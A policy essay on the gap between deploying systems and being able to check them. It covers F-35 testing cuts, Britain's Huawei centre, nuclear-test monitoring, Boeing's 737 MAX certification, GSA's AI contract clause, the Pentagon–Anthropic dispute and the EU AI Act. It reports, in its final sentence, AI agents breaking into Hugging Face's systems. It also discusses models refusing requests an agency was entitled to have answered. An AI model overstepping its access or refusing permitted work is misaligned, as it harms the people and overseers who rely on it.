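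Buying early also makes faults more expensive to correct. According to GAO, Lockheed Martin found in 2008 that the cooling system would need more air from the engine than planned. The company asked for a change to the engine in 2013, but officials decided it was too late. They accepted more wear and maintenance instead, at an estimated cost of $38 billion over the life of the fleet.

The factory did learn from early production. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* records that the time spent on scrap and repairs fell by 47 per cent per aircraft between 2016 and 2023. But each major upgrade brings a new delay. From July 2023 the services refused aircraft with new computers because the software did not work properly. A year later they began accepting the aircraft for training, with some combat functions switched off. DOT&E did not expect proper operational tests of that version until about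 two years after deliveries began.

### Cutting the test office

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Some of the 126 posts were vacant. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) puts the number filled at 106, while an official told DefenseScoop that 82 civilians worked there.

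Hegseth said the change would save $300 million a year and remove redundant work that slowed weapons deliveries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). That November he defended his wider changes to weapons buying: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Troops do face danger while they wait for equipment, as Britain found when its Chinook Mk3s sat in storage. But Warren and a House colleague, Donald Norcross, complained in August 2026 that the Pentagon had produced no analysis to justify the cuts. Unnamed sources cited in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) gave a different motive, saying that the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, a proposed missile-defence system, had partly triggered Hegseth's order.

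The office had recovered to 45 posts by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly for ordinary reasons such as finished tests and cancelled weapons. That still left nearly four programmes for each authorised post, up from about two. Staff told GAO that they had too many programmes or were covering subjects they did not know, and there were particular gaps in electronic warfare. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that this kind of overload will leave suppliers with more real authority.

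The office also lost access to test data for about two months. It had a legal right to the data, but an outside contractor kept the records, and Hegseth's order had stopped the contractor's work.

The Pentagon has a faster route for buying weapons, called the middle tier of acquisition. By February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 efforts using this route. Staff feared that the services might choose it to avoid tests.

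Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) points out that GAO identified a risk but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. DOT&E's acting director, Carroll Quade, wrote in the office's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it had continued to ensure adequate testing. The lack of known failures is not very reassuring, because fewer testers will find fewer failures.

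Outsiders also lost easy access to the office's findings on 30 July 2026, when it removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports. POGO (2026) could still open the files in mid-August and has published copies. In Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. The reports were unclassified and had been public for years, so although AI makes it easier to combine scattered facts, withdrawing them mostly inconveniences people who had not already saved copies.

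Congress made the test office independent by law, but left its staffing largely to the secretary whose programmes it tests. To address this, Congress used the defence act for 2026 to require the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job.

### The laboratory that Huawei paid for

Britain's main telephone company, BT, chose Huawei as a major supplier in 2005. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee later found that officials had known of Huawei's interest since 2003 but did not tell ministers until 2006. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in November 2010, five years after BT's choice.

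Huawei indirectly owned the centre, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board. The company also paid for it and supplied the source code. The people who read the code had British security clearances. From 2014, a board chaired by an official from GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, oversaw their work. Government departments, network operators and Huawei had seats on the board, which advised the prime minister's national security adviser. Auditors checked each year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering.

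The centre's record suggests that it did not go easy on Huawei, which paid for it, although some American voting-machine laboratories may have gone easy on the companies that paid them. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* said the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated", but the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2018 Annual Report* offered "only limited assurance" that they could be mitigated in the long term. Huawei could not sack the board, and the operators and intelligence officials on it had good reason to want bad news early.

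The board meant that the centre could not find out enough about Huawei's equipment to be confident in it, not that the equipment was known to be dangerous. One reason was that the centre had trouble matching Huawei's source code to deployed software. The government wanted that check for every product version in British networks, according to a passage from the 2018 report quoted by Commsrisk, a telecoms site. The centre was still far from that goal in 2020.

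The code was also poor. In 2019 the board reported that software for one mobile base station contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, the free encryption program. If someone found a flaw in OpenSSL, Huawei's engineers would have to find and fix every affected copy. The same software used hundreds of unsafe commands that copy data without checking whether it fits in the space available, which attackers commonly exploit to get in. Li and Soo reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the board did not blame the defects on Chinese state interference. Huawei had promised to spend $2 billion on better engineering, but Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear* reports that in 2021 the board still saw "no overall improvement" in software quality.

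Until that year, the government could advise operators but had no specific power to make them remove a supplier's equipment. The centre also depended on Huawei's cooperation, much as outside evaluators of AI models depend on the developers. The centre had something to offer in return, because Huawei needed British officials to tolerate its presence in the market.

The order of events suggests that American sanctions, not the centre's findings, triggered the ban:

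- On 28 January 2020, after two reports of limited assurance, the government decided that Huawei could supply up to 35 per cent of the less sensitive parts of Britain's 5G mobile networks.
- On 15 May, the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology.
- On 14 July, the government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year and to remove what they had by 2027.

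The centre found nothing between January and July that would explain the change. American officials had been pressing Britain for a ban, and so had members of the governing party, who rebelled in Parliament in March. These pressures probably mattered too, but they had not been enough in January.

The findings still had some influence. British security officials argued that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar chips, and said they could not be confident of managing the risk. This was easier to believe because the centre had been unable to fully verify Huawei's existing products. So the ban depended partly on a forecast that future checks would fail. The January limit of 35 per cent also reflected years of experience with Huawei's software.

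The Telecommunications (Security) Act became law in November 2021, 11 years after the centre opened and even longer after operators began installing Huawei's equipment. The Act let ministers designate a supplier as a risk, order operators to restrict or remove its equipment, and fine those that disobeyed up to 10 per cent of turnover. In October 2022 ministers used it to make the 2027 deadline legally binding on 35 operators. The government estimated in 2020 that its decisions on Huawei would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

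### Rehearsing a treaty that did not exist

A ban on nuclear tests is hard to agree on if countries can cheat without anyone noticing. When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned most kinds of test in 1963, they left out underground explosions, partly because they could not agree on inspections to settle whether a tremor was a bomb or an earthquake.

In July 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal to set up a Group of Scientific Experts to design a worldwide system for detecting nuclear explosions. Its members came from both sides of the Cold War. They had no power over anyone's weapons, and their governments paid for their work.

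Seismologists can estimate how far away a tremor was from the time between the arrival of its pressure waves and its slower shear waves. If pressure waves travel at 8 kilometres a second and shear waves at 4.5, a station 360 kilometres away detects the first after 45 seconds and the second after 80, so a gap of 35 seconds indicates that distance. Readings from several stations then give the location. An explosion usually makes weaker shear waves relative to its pressure waves than an earthquake does, because it pushes rock outwards in all directions, whereas in an earthquake two masses of rock slide past each other.

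The group tested its design in three large rehearsals. In 1984, 37 countries exchanged basic measurements from 75 stations. In 1991, participants also sent the recorded waveforms, which let analysts in other countries check the measurements. From January 1995, stations sent continuous data to a single prototype centre near Washington.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996, and its seismic network followed the design from the 1995 rehearsal. Member states now pay for the network according to their wealth, and all can access its data. The organisation in Vienna that runs the network reports what the stations recorded, but leaves each state to judge whether a nuclear test took place.

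North Korea, which had not signed the treaty, carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006. Only about 60 per cent of the planned stations were working, but more than 20 seismic stations detected the test, including one in Bolivia. Member states received a first automatic estimate of its time, place and size within about two hours. Analysts later narrowed the location to an area of about 880 square kilometres, within the 1,000 the treaty allows for an inspection.

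The explosion had a magnitude of about 4.1. A common formula for tests in hard rock relates magnitude *m* to explosive power *Y* in kilotons:

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

This gives about a third of a kiloton, well below the one-kiloton explosions the designers mainly had in mind. Two weeks after the test, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected xenon-133, a radioactive gas, and wind calculations showed that it could have come from North Korea. About five-sixths of the gas would have decayed by then.

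North Korea announced the 2006 test in advance, which made it easier to detect. The network did less well with the country's second test, in 2009. Many more seismic stations recorded that explosion, but no station found radioactive gas from it, so the evidence that it was nuclear was less direct. A country might muffle a small test by setting it off in a large underground cavity.

The scientists had twenty years to prepare largely because their governments were not ready to stop testing nuclear weapons. Few buyers of voting machines or aircraft will have that much time. Seismologists could monitor North Korea without its permission because seismic waves cross borders, whereas the British centre could examine only what Huawei gave it.

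The treaty has never come into force because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The US Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48 in 1999, and some opponents argued that small or muffled tests could escape detection. States can therefore use the monitoring data but cannot demand an on-site inspection. This is an unusually clear case of a negative lag, because a working check has existed for years while governments still lack the control right it was meant to support.

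### Boeing checks Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve every new airliner design in the United States and has long let manufacturers' engineers do some of the checking. The agency used to choose individual engineers at Boeing and deal with them directly. From 2009, Boeing chose them itself, and they reported to Boeing managers. By the late 2010s, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw some 1,500 of them.

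The Federal Aviation Administration handed more of the work of approving the 737 MAX to Boeing as the process went on. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The plans set out how Boeing would show that each part of the aircraft met the rules.

Delegation meant the FAA could miss a change it would have wanted to examine. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which made it handle differently in steep climbs. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. In March 2016 the company extended MCAS to lower speeds and increased the furthest it could move the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could set it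 off repeatedly.

Some FAA staff heard about the change, but important officials did not. The group that decided what pilots had to learn believed that MCAS worked only in rare, high-speed conditions, and agreed to leave it out of the manual. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived this group. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury later acquitted him. An international panel of regulators concluded that the FAA would probably have examined MCAS more closely if the agency's engineers had fully understood it.

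The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft's flight-control software, MCAS, responded to false sensor readings on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if the problem wasn't corrected. The agency warned pilots but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It could have grounded the aircraft at any time, but did so only on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and many other authorities had grounded it.

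Delegation does not always fail so badly. American airlines had an excellent safety record while Boeing's employees did this work, and those employees often knew more about the aircraft than any government inspector could. But in a 2016 survey inside Boeing, 39 per cent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each person who checks designs on its behalf, and limited delegation for new safety-critical features until the agency understands them. Congress did not end delegation altogether. The FAA's acting head had told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

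## Government purchases of AI: rights to use, test and suspend

Since 19 October 2026, a standard contract clause has let US federal agencies test the language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) they buy and stop using them at any time. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, wrote the clause for contracts it administers. The GSA did not set up a testing body like the Pentagon's test office or Britain's Huawei centre, so agencies have to find their own testers.

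### Three versions of the clause

GSA published a draft of its AI contract clause on 6 March, a revised draft on 17 June and the final text in late September. The clause is a class deviation, which lasts until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent through formal rulemaking (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). According to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause covers products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It does not cover models that a contractor uses only internally.

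| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Any lawful government purpose | The purposes and scope of the contract or order | No sign that the March wording returned |
| Automated tests by the government | At any time, with its own benchmarks | Same, but it must reveal the benchmarks if it penalises a contractor for bias | Right kept; contractors must make best efforts to provide the tools |
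| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | Same | At any time |
| Notice of changes that make the model worse | Within seven days of identifying the change | Same, or as soon as practicable if the change is unplanned or an emergency | Within seven days of identifying a material change |
| Conflict with the vendor's terms | The clause prevails | The clause prevails | The clause prevails, even over click-through agreements |

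GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government the widest right, an irrevocable licence for the length of the contract to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It also barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies. A vendor can restrict a model through terms of use, filters around the model, or training that leads the model to refuse some requests. The draft overrode the terms and apparently the filters, but it did not require anyone to retrain the model, so the model could still have refused requests that an agency had a right to have answered.

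GSA dropped both provisions in June, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The licence now covered only the commercial features an agency needed for the contract, though an agency could still write a very broad purpose into its own order. GSA probably did not restore the March wording in the final text, because Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, lists the changes since June and mentions no return to a broader licence. In the same article, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had criticised the June draft, called the result "really scaled-back".

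The drafts tied suspension to performance problems, but the final text lets an agency suspend for any reason. If an agency terminates for cause, the contractor may have to pay the cost of removing the system, up to 25 per cent of the order's value.

### What an agency needs to use these rights

An agency can suspend an AI system without any evidence, but it will rarely want to if its staff depend on the system and have no replacement. It is then like a buyer who rubber-stamps in Aghion and Tirole's model. The agency needs a test to determine whether it has a good reason to suspend the system.

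Suppose a benefits office uses a model to summarise 500 claims a day, and will suspend the model if more than 5 per cent of its summaries are wrong. The office tests it on 100 claims and finds eight wrong summaries. A model exactly at the limit would do at least that badly in about 13 per cent of such tests, so this result is weak grounds for shutting down a service. Eighty wrong summaries in 1,000 would be convincing, because a model at the limit would produce at least that many less than once in 10,000 tests.

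A specialist in benefits law has to check the 1,000 summaries. At ten minutes each, this takes about 167 hours, or four weeks of full-time work. The clause provides for automated tests, which would save most of that work, but a specialist would still have to check that the grading program marks the answers correctly. Even a good automated test covers only a sample of the model's behaviour.

The office also had to choose the 5 per cent. The March draft let the government assess bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other quality it chose, but set no pass mark for any of them. The final text keeps this list. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, told Will that she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Two officials who disagree about what the phrase means could run the same test and reach opposite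 verdicts.

The drafts let agencies keep their benchmarks secret, which makes sense because a developer that knows the questions can train its model on them. But a contractor cannot point out flaws in a test it cannot see. The June draft's rule on revealing the benchmarks was a reasonable compromise, though it covered only penalties for bias.

### Which model is running

A test result applies to the version that the agency tested, and the vendor may replace that version within months. When a contractor replaces a model, the clause requires it to make reasonable efforts to let the agency try the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days if the change is major and 15 if it is minor. The benefits office's specialist would need almost the whole 30 days to check 1,000 summaries. To check that many in 15 days, the office would need two specialists.

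The contractor must also report any change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the model less accurate, within seven days of identifying the change. The report can come long after the change itself. If the developer alters the model on 1 March and the contractor identifies the change on 20 March, the report may not arrive until 27 March. By then the benefits office will have used the altered model for 26 days, on about 13,000 claims.

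An agency therefore has to keep its own record of which version it is using. Many developers put a date in a model's full name, which helps, but a product may send different requests to different models, and a vendor can change the instructions or filters around a model without changing its name. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) notes that the final clause requires products that act in several steps to supply a summary of those steps, including which model handled a request, if the product records it. Under the clause, this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", but an agency can still use it to detect that a different model has replaced the one it tested.

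A customer can also lose its tests at the same time as a model. Zava notes that Anthropic gave customers 61 days' notice that it would retire one of its models on 30 November 2026. OpenAI had scheduled its own testing service to shut down on the same day. A customer that had built its tests on that service would have had to rebuild them while testing a replacement model.

An agency can avoid surprise changes by running an *open-weight* model on its own computers. Anyone can download the trained parameters of such a model, and the agency's version changes only when the agency changes it. In a letter quoted in Will (2026), *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, more than 230 companies argued that users can inspect and modify these models as well as run them. Having the parameters gives testers a fixed version to work on, though it doesn't show that the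 model is reliable. The strongest closed models are not available as open-weight models.

### Who would run the tests

The March draft gave the testing right to "the Government", which it defined as any body entitled to buy through GSA. A small agency and the Department of Defense would hold the same right, but they have very different resources for using it.

The best evidence on agencies' capacity is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which examined 13 AI purchases at GSA and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. Officials at all four agencies told GAO that they were not prepared to share lessons from their AI purchases because their policies did not require them to collect any. GAO cited contract terms on testing and data rights as examples of what the agencies were not passing on. An official who wrote a good testing requirement for one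 purchase had no regular way to share it with the next buyer. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to change this.

GAO also found that companies sometimes offered AI to agencies that had not asked for it. An agency that starts with a product instead of a requirement has no obvious standard to test it against. Many agencies buy AI as a continuing service, which makes it easier for the vendor to change the model later.

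These findings are only indirect evidence about testing. GAO chose the 13 purchases to cover a range of uses and does not treat them as representative. Their contracts date from 2018 to early 2025, before the clause existed. An agency may also test well without recording what it learned. But agencies reported that their use of AI more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, so the number of products to test is probably growing much faster than the number of people who know how to test them.

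In August 2025 GSA opened USAi, a platform on which agencies can try models from several companies and compare them before buying. It spares each agency from arranging its own access, and other agencies could reuse a test that one develops there. But the clause gives agencies a more useful right, to test a product "as deployed and configured for government users". The benefits office's product may combine a model with its own instructions, filters and a database of regulations. If the database is out of date, the product will give wrong answers even if the model alone did well on USAi.

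GSA or the federal centre that tests leading AI models could test security or general accuracy for all agencies. The benefits office would still have to write some tests itself, because only it is likely to know which mistakes in a claim are dangerous.

### Sellers who cannot see inside the product

Aghion and Tirole's model assumes the supplier knows its product better than the buyer does. With AI, the company that signs the contract may know little more about the product than the agency does. *GSA's New AI Clause*, by Baker Botts, gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool depends on a large developer's model, which the company uses under a click-through agreement it cannot negotiate.

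Contractors made this their main complaint. In *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal suppliers, objected that a contractor often learns of a change to someone else's model only if the developer publishes release notes. The contractor cannot make the developer give notice or hand over its test methods. Palantir, which builds data platforms for governments, asked GSA to withdraw the June draft. Will reports that Palantir told GSA it was "irrational" to hold a platform company responsible for every aspect of another company's model.

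Nvidia objected that the June draft could impose duties on the publishers of open models, who may never see government data. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence in June but thought the duties on open-weight developers were unworkable.

GSA conceded several of these points. Subcontractors now have duties only if they handle government data, and the main contractor must make "best efforts" to vet them. If another company retires the underlying model, the contractor must pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor model when it becomes available.

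These changes are fairer to small contractors but weaken agencies' rights to information. The seven-day period starts only when the contractor identifies a change, and a contractor that cannot see the model may never identify one. The coalition suggested that GSA negotiate terms directly with the leading developers and publish a list of those it accepts. Developers, who know when their models change, would then have to give notice, and GSA has far more bargaining power with them than a firm of 200 people does.

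### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 the AI company Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. They then failed to agree on how the military could use Anthropic's Claude models. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States.

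Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two limits in a statement on 26 February 2026. He argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, and said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

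Pentagon officials replied that they did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, but that a private company should not dictate how the armed forces make operational decisions. This was a good argument, because voters can remove a government but not a supplier's management, and a commander cannot safely rely on a tool whose maker might object to a lawful operation.

The surveillance dispute was about who may decide how Claude is used, and no test of the model could have settled that. The weapons dispute was partly about the same question, but it also depended on whether the model was reliable enough, which is a factual question. A contract for "all lawful purposes" settles only who decides. A lawful use can still fail, as the Chinook Mk3's cockpit might have failed in cloud.

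Anthropic's knowledge of its model did not give it authority over military policy. The Pentagon had that authority, but it could not easily have found out alone how often the model would mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one, and neither could Anthropic. The developer may never see the classified conditions in which the military would use the model, and the military does not know how the developer trained it. The Pentagon's test office would be a natural place to combine what each side knows, but in January it was still short of staff after the 2025 cuts.

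On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a *supply-chain risk*, a legal category meant for suppliers whose products could expose government systems to sabotage or spying. A week later GSA released its first draft clause, which included a licence for any lawful purpose. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes the dispute as part of the draft's background.

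Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers, and the courts disagreed:

- On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation".
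- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to see a national-security risk in continuing to build Claude into its systems.

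The second ruling supports the Pentagon's restrictions on its own use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and said it might seek further review.

The courts were deciding whether the department had acted within the law, so their rulings are poor evidence about how reliable Claude would be in a weapon. In the litigation, government lawyers claimed that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude during a military operation, and the company replied that it had no way to reach the copies on military networks. A buyer that runs the model on its own computers can partly check such a claim by recording a fingerprint of the model's files on delivery and comparing it with a later one, as with compiled software.

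### Why take the rights now

GSA has good reasons to acquire the rights to test and suspend AI products before most agencies can use those rights well. If a benefits office develops a good test in two years, it can run that test on the product already in use without reopening the contract. A vendor that expects surprise tests also has a reason to check its own product more carefully, even if few agencies run them. Drug companies improved their trials partly because the FDA could refuse their products.

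The clause also has a drawback for agencies. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, which represents technology companies, told Will that parts of the final text could still discourage firms from selling to the government. If the best vendors stay away, agencies will have to buy weaker products, even if they have strong rights over them.

A broad right of use is harder to justify on the same grounds, because it lets officials give a model work that nobody has tested it for, whereas an unused right to test leaves the agency no worse off. The danger is greater if the vendor set its limits because it knew the model was unreliable. Supporters of a broad right can fairly say that officials cannot list every future use in a contract and may need a new one in an emergency.

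An agency could hold a broad right to use an AI system and still require a test before each new high-risk use. The White House budget office already requires roughly this of civilian agencies, which must test "high-impact" AI and assess its effects before relying on it. But its policy exempts national security systems, and the Pentagon's most dangerous uses would fall under that exemption.

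## AI laws: duties written before there are means to check them

The General Services Administration's clause covers only the AI that American agencies buy, but a law can apply to every company that sells AI in a jurisdiction. The European Union's AI Act does this for many kinds of AI, while California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the companies that develop the most advanced models. Legislators wrote most of the duties in these laws before anyone had settled how to check whether companies were meeting them.

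### Europe's plan for checking high-risk systems

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages. The heaviest duties concern *high-risk* systems. Some of these do sensitive jobs, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets welfare benefits, and others are safety components of products that European law already regulates, such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, its developer must complete a *conformity assessment*, a procedure to establish that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight.

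These requirements are general. For example, the people overseeing a system must be able to "correctly interpret" its output, but the Act does not define how accurate their interpretation has to be. Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details. Two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the European Commission's request. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal. Once a standard is listed, a company that follows it has a *presumption of conformity*, meaning authorities assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers.

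The type of system determines who assesses it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes *notified bodies*, independent organisations that member states designate to examine a developer's documents and test its system. The paper gives the impression that these bodies will assess systems for hiring, education and welfare, but developers assess those systems themselves. Among the sensitive uses, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need a notified body, and a developer that follows the official standards in full can still choose to assess its own system. Until those standards exist, the developer must use a notified body, so late standards also give these bodies more work.

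### Late standards and a last-minute delay

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) reports that the deadline slipped from April 2025 to August 2026, the month the first high-risk duties were due to begin. The drafting committee blamed the delay on the novelty of the subject, the need for agreement among participants from more than 20 countries, and an influx of experts who had never written a standard.

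In October 2025 the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by skipping the final vote on a standard if its public consultation went well. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they would then leave comments from the consultation for the next version. A company could therefore gain a presumption of conformity by following a standard with faults that reviewers had already pointed out.

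Only one of the main standards was ready by the time the duties were due:

- **Quality management.** The standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.
- **Risk management.** CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a draft for comment in May 2026.
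- **Cybersecurity.** iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists a consultation that began in May 2026 and a publication date in January 2027.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls the first of these, a quality management standard, a significant milestone. The standard covers how a company organises its work, so a company could follow it perfectly and still sell a system that ranks job applicants badly.

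National governments were late too. They had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act, but *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. When the European Commission proposed to amend the Act that November, it cited missing standards and delays in setting up authorities and assessment bodies.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due. It postponed the duties for sensitive uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

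The Commission had wanted a more flexible delay. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, its proposal would have started the duties for sensitive uses once standards and assessment arrangements were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest. The final text has fixed dates, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again. Tying the start date to the standards would have put the means of checking before the duties, but it would also have rewarded delay, and companies that would benefit help write the standards.

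The new dates may be tight for notified bodies. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, warns that governments may be unable to start designating them under the AI Act until early 2027. Its members have an interest in avoiding a second round of designation, but the timetable is awkward even without their warning. Under certain conditions, the amendment gives existing notified bodies 18 months in which they can assess AI in the products they already cover. This permission expires in January 2028, about six months before the duties for those products begin.

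The delay also exempts more systems from the requirements. Companies can keep selling a high-risk system launched before the new dates, provided they do not significantly change its design. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the Act is expected to take full effect in 2028. Developers of older systems intended for public authorities, however, have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A welfare office could therefore be using an unassessed system six years after the Act entered into force.

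The amendment is in one respect an exception to the pattern in aircraft and voting machines. European legislators noticed that the checks were not ready and postponed the duties, whereas American states had to replace their voting machines before the federal testing programme existed. The postponement delayed the protections by at least a year. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that it only gave the EU more time, because the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. If she is right, the standards writers will face the same difficulties in 2027.

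### The AI Office's powers and staff

The Act has separate rules for *general-purpose* models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable ones must test them, reduce risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the office's powers to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order the developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

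The Act also lets the AI Office ask for source code and appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations. Britain's Huawei centre had nothing comparable. The Office therefore has both control and access rights on paper, and if it lacks anything, it will be the ability to check.

The EU's AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Of these, 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had proposed 38 more posts, but they depended on the 2027 budget. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

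Under the amendment, the Office now also supervises many AI products whose developer made the underlying model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The amendment says the Commission should give the Office adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

Still, only a few companies make the most capable models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign and research group, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on them. If it did, the 38-person safety team could assign about seven people to each of five leading developers. The team can also draw on a panel of 60 independent scientists. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Office has opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on someone else's model. A whistleblower could reveal, for instance,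 that a developer had skipped a test.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Office will have only the companies' own accounts until it compares their answers with company records or examines the models itself.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three American state laws rely mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report serious incidents to the state. The table draws on two summaries from 2026, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

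| Law | Takes effect | Some main duties | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | State officials receive reports and the attorney general can sue, but no independent audit is required |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Register; publish a framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
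| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to the other two | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 |

New York's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, but a short deadline helps only if an event counts as an incident and the company notices it. California's definition of an incident was too narrow to cover the break-in to Hugging Face's systems by OpenAI agents.

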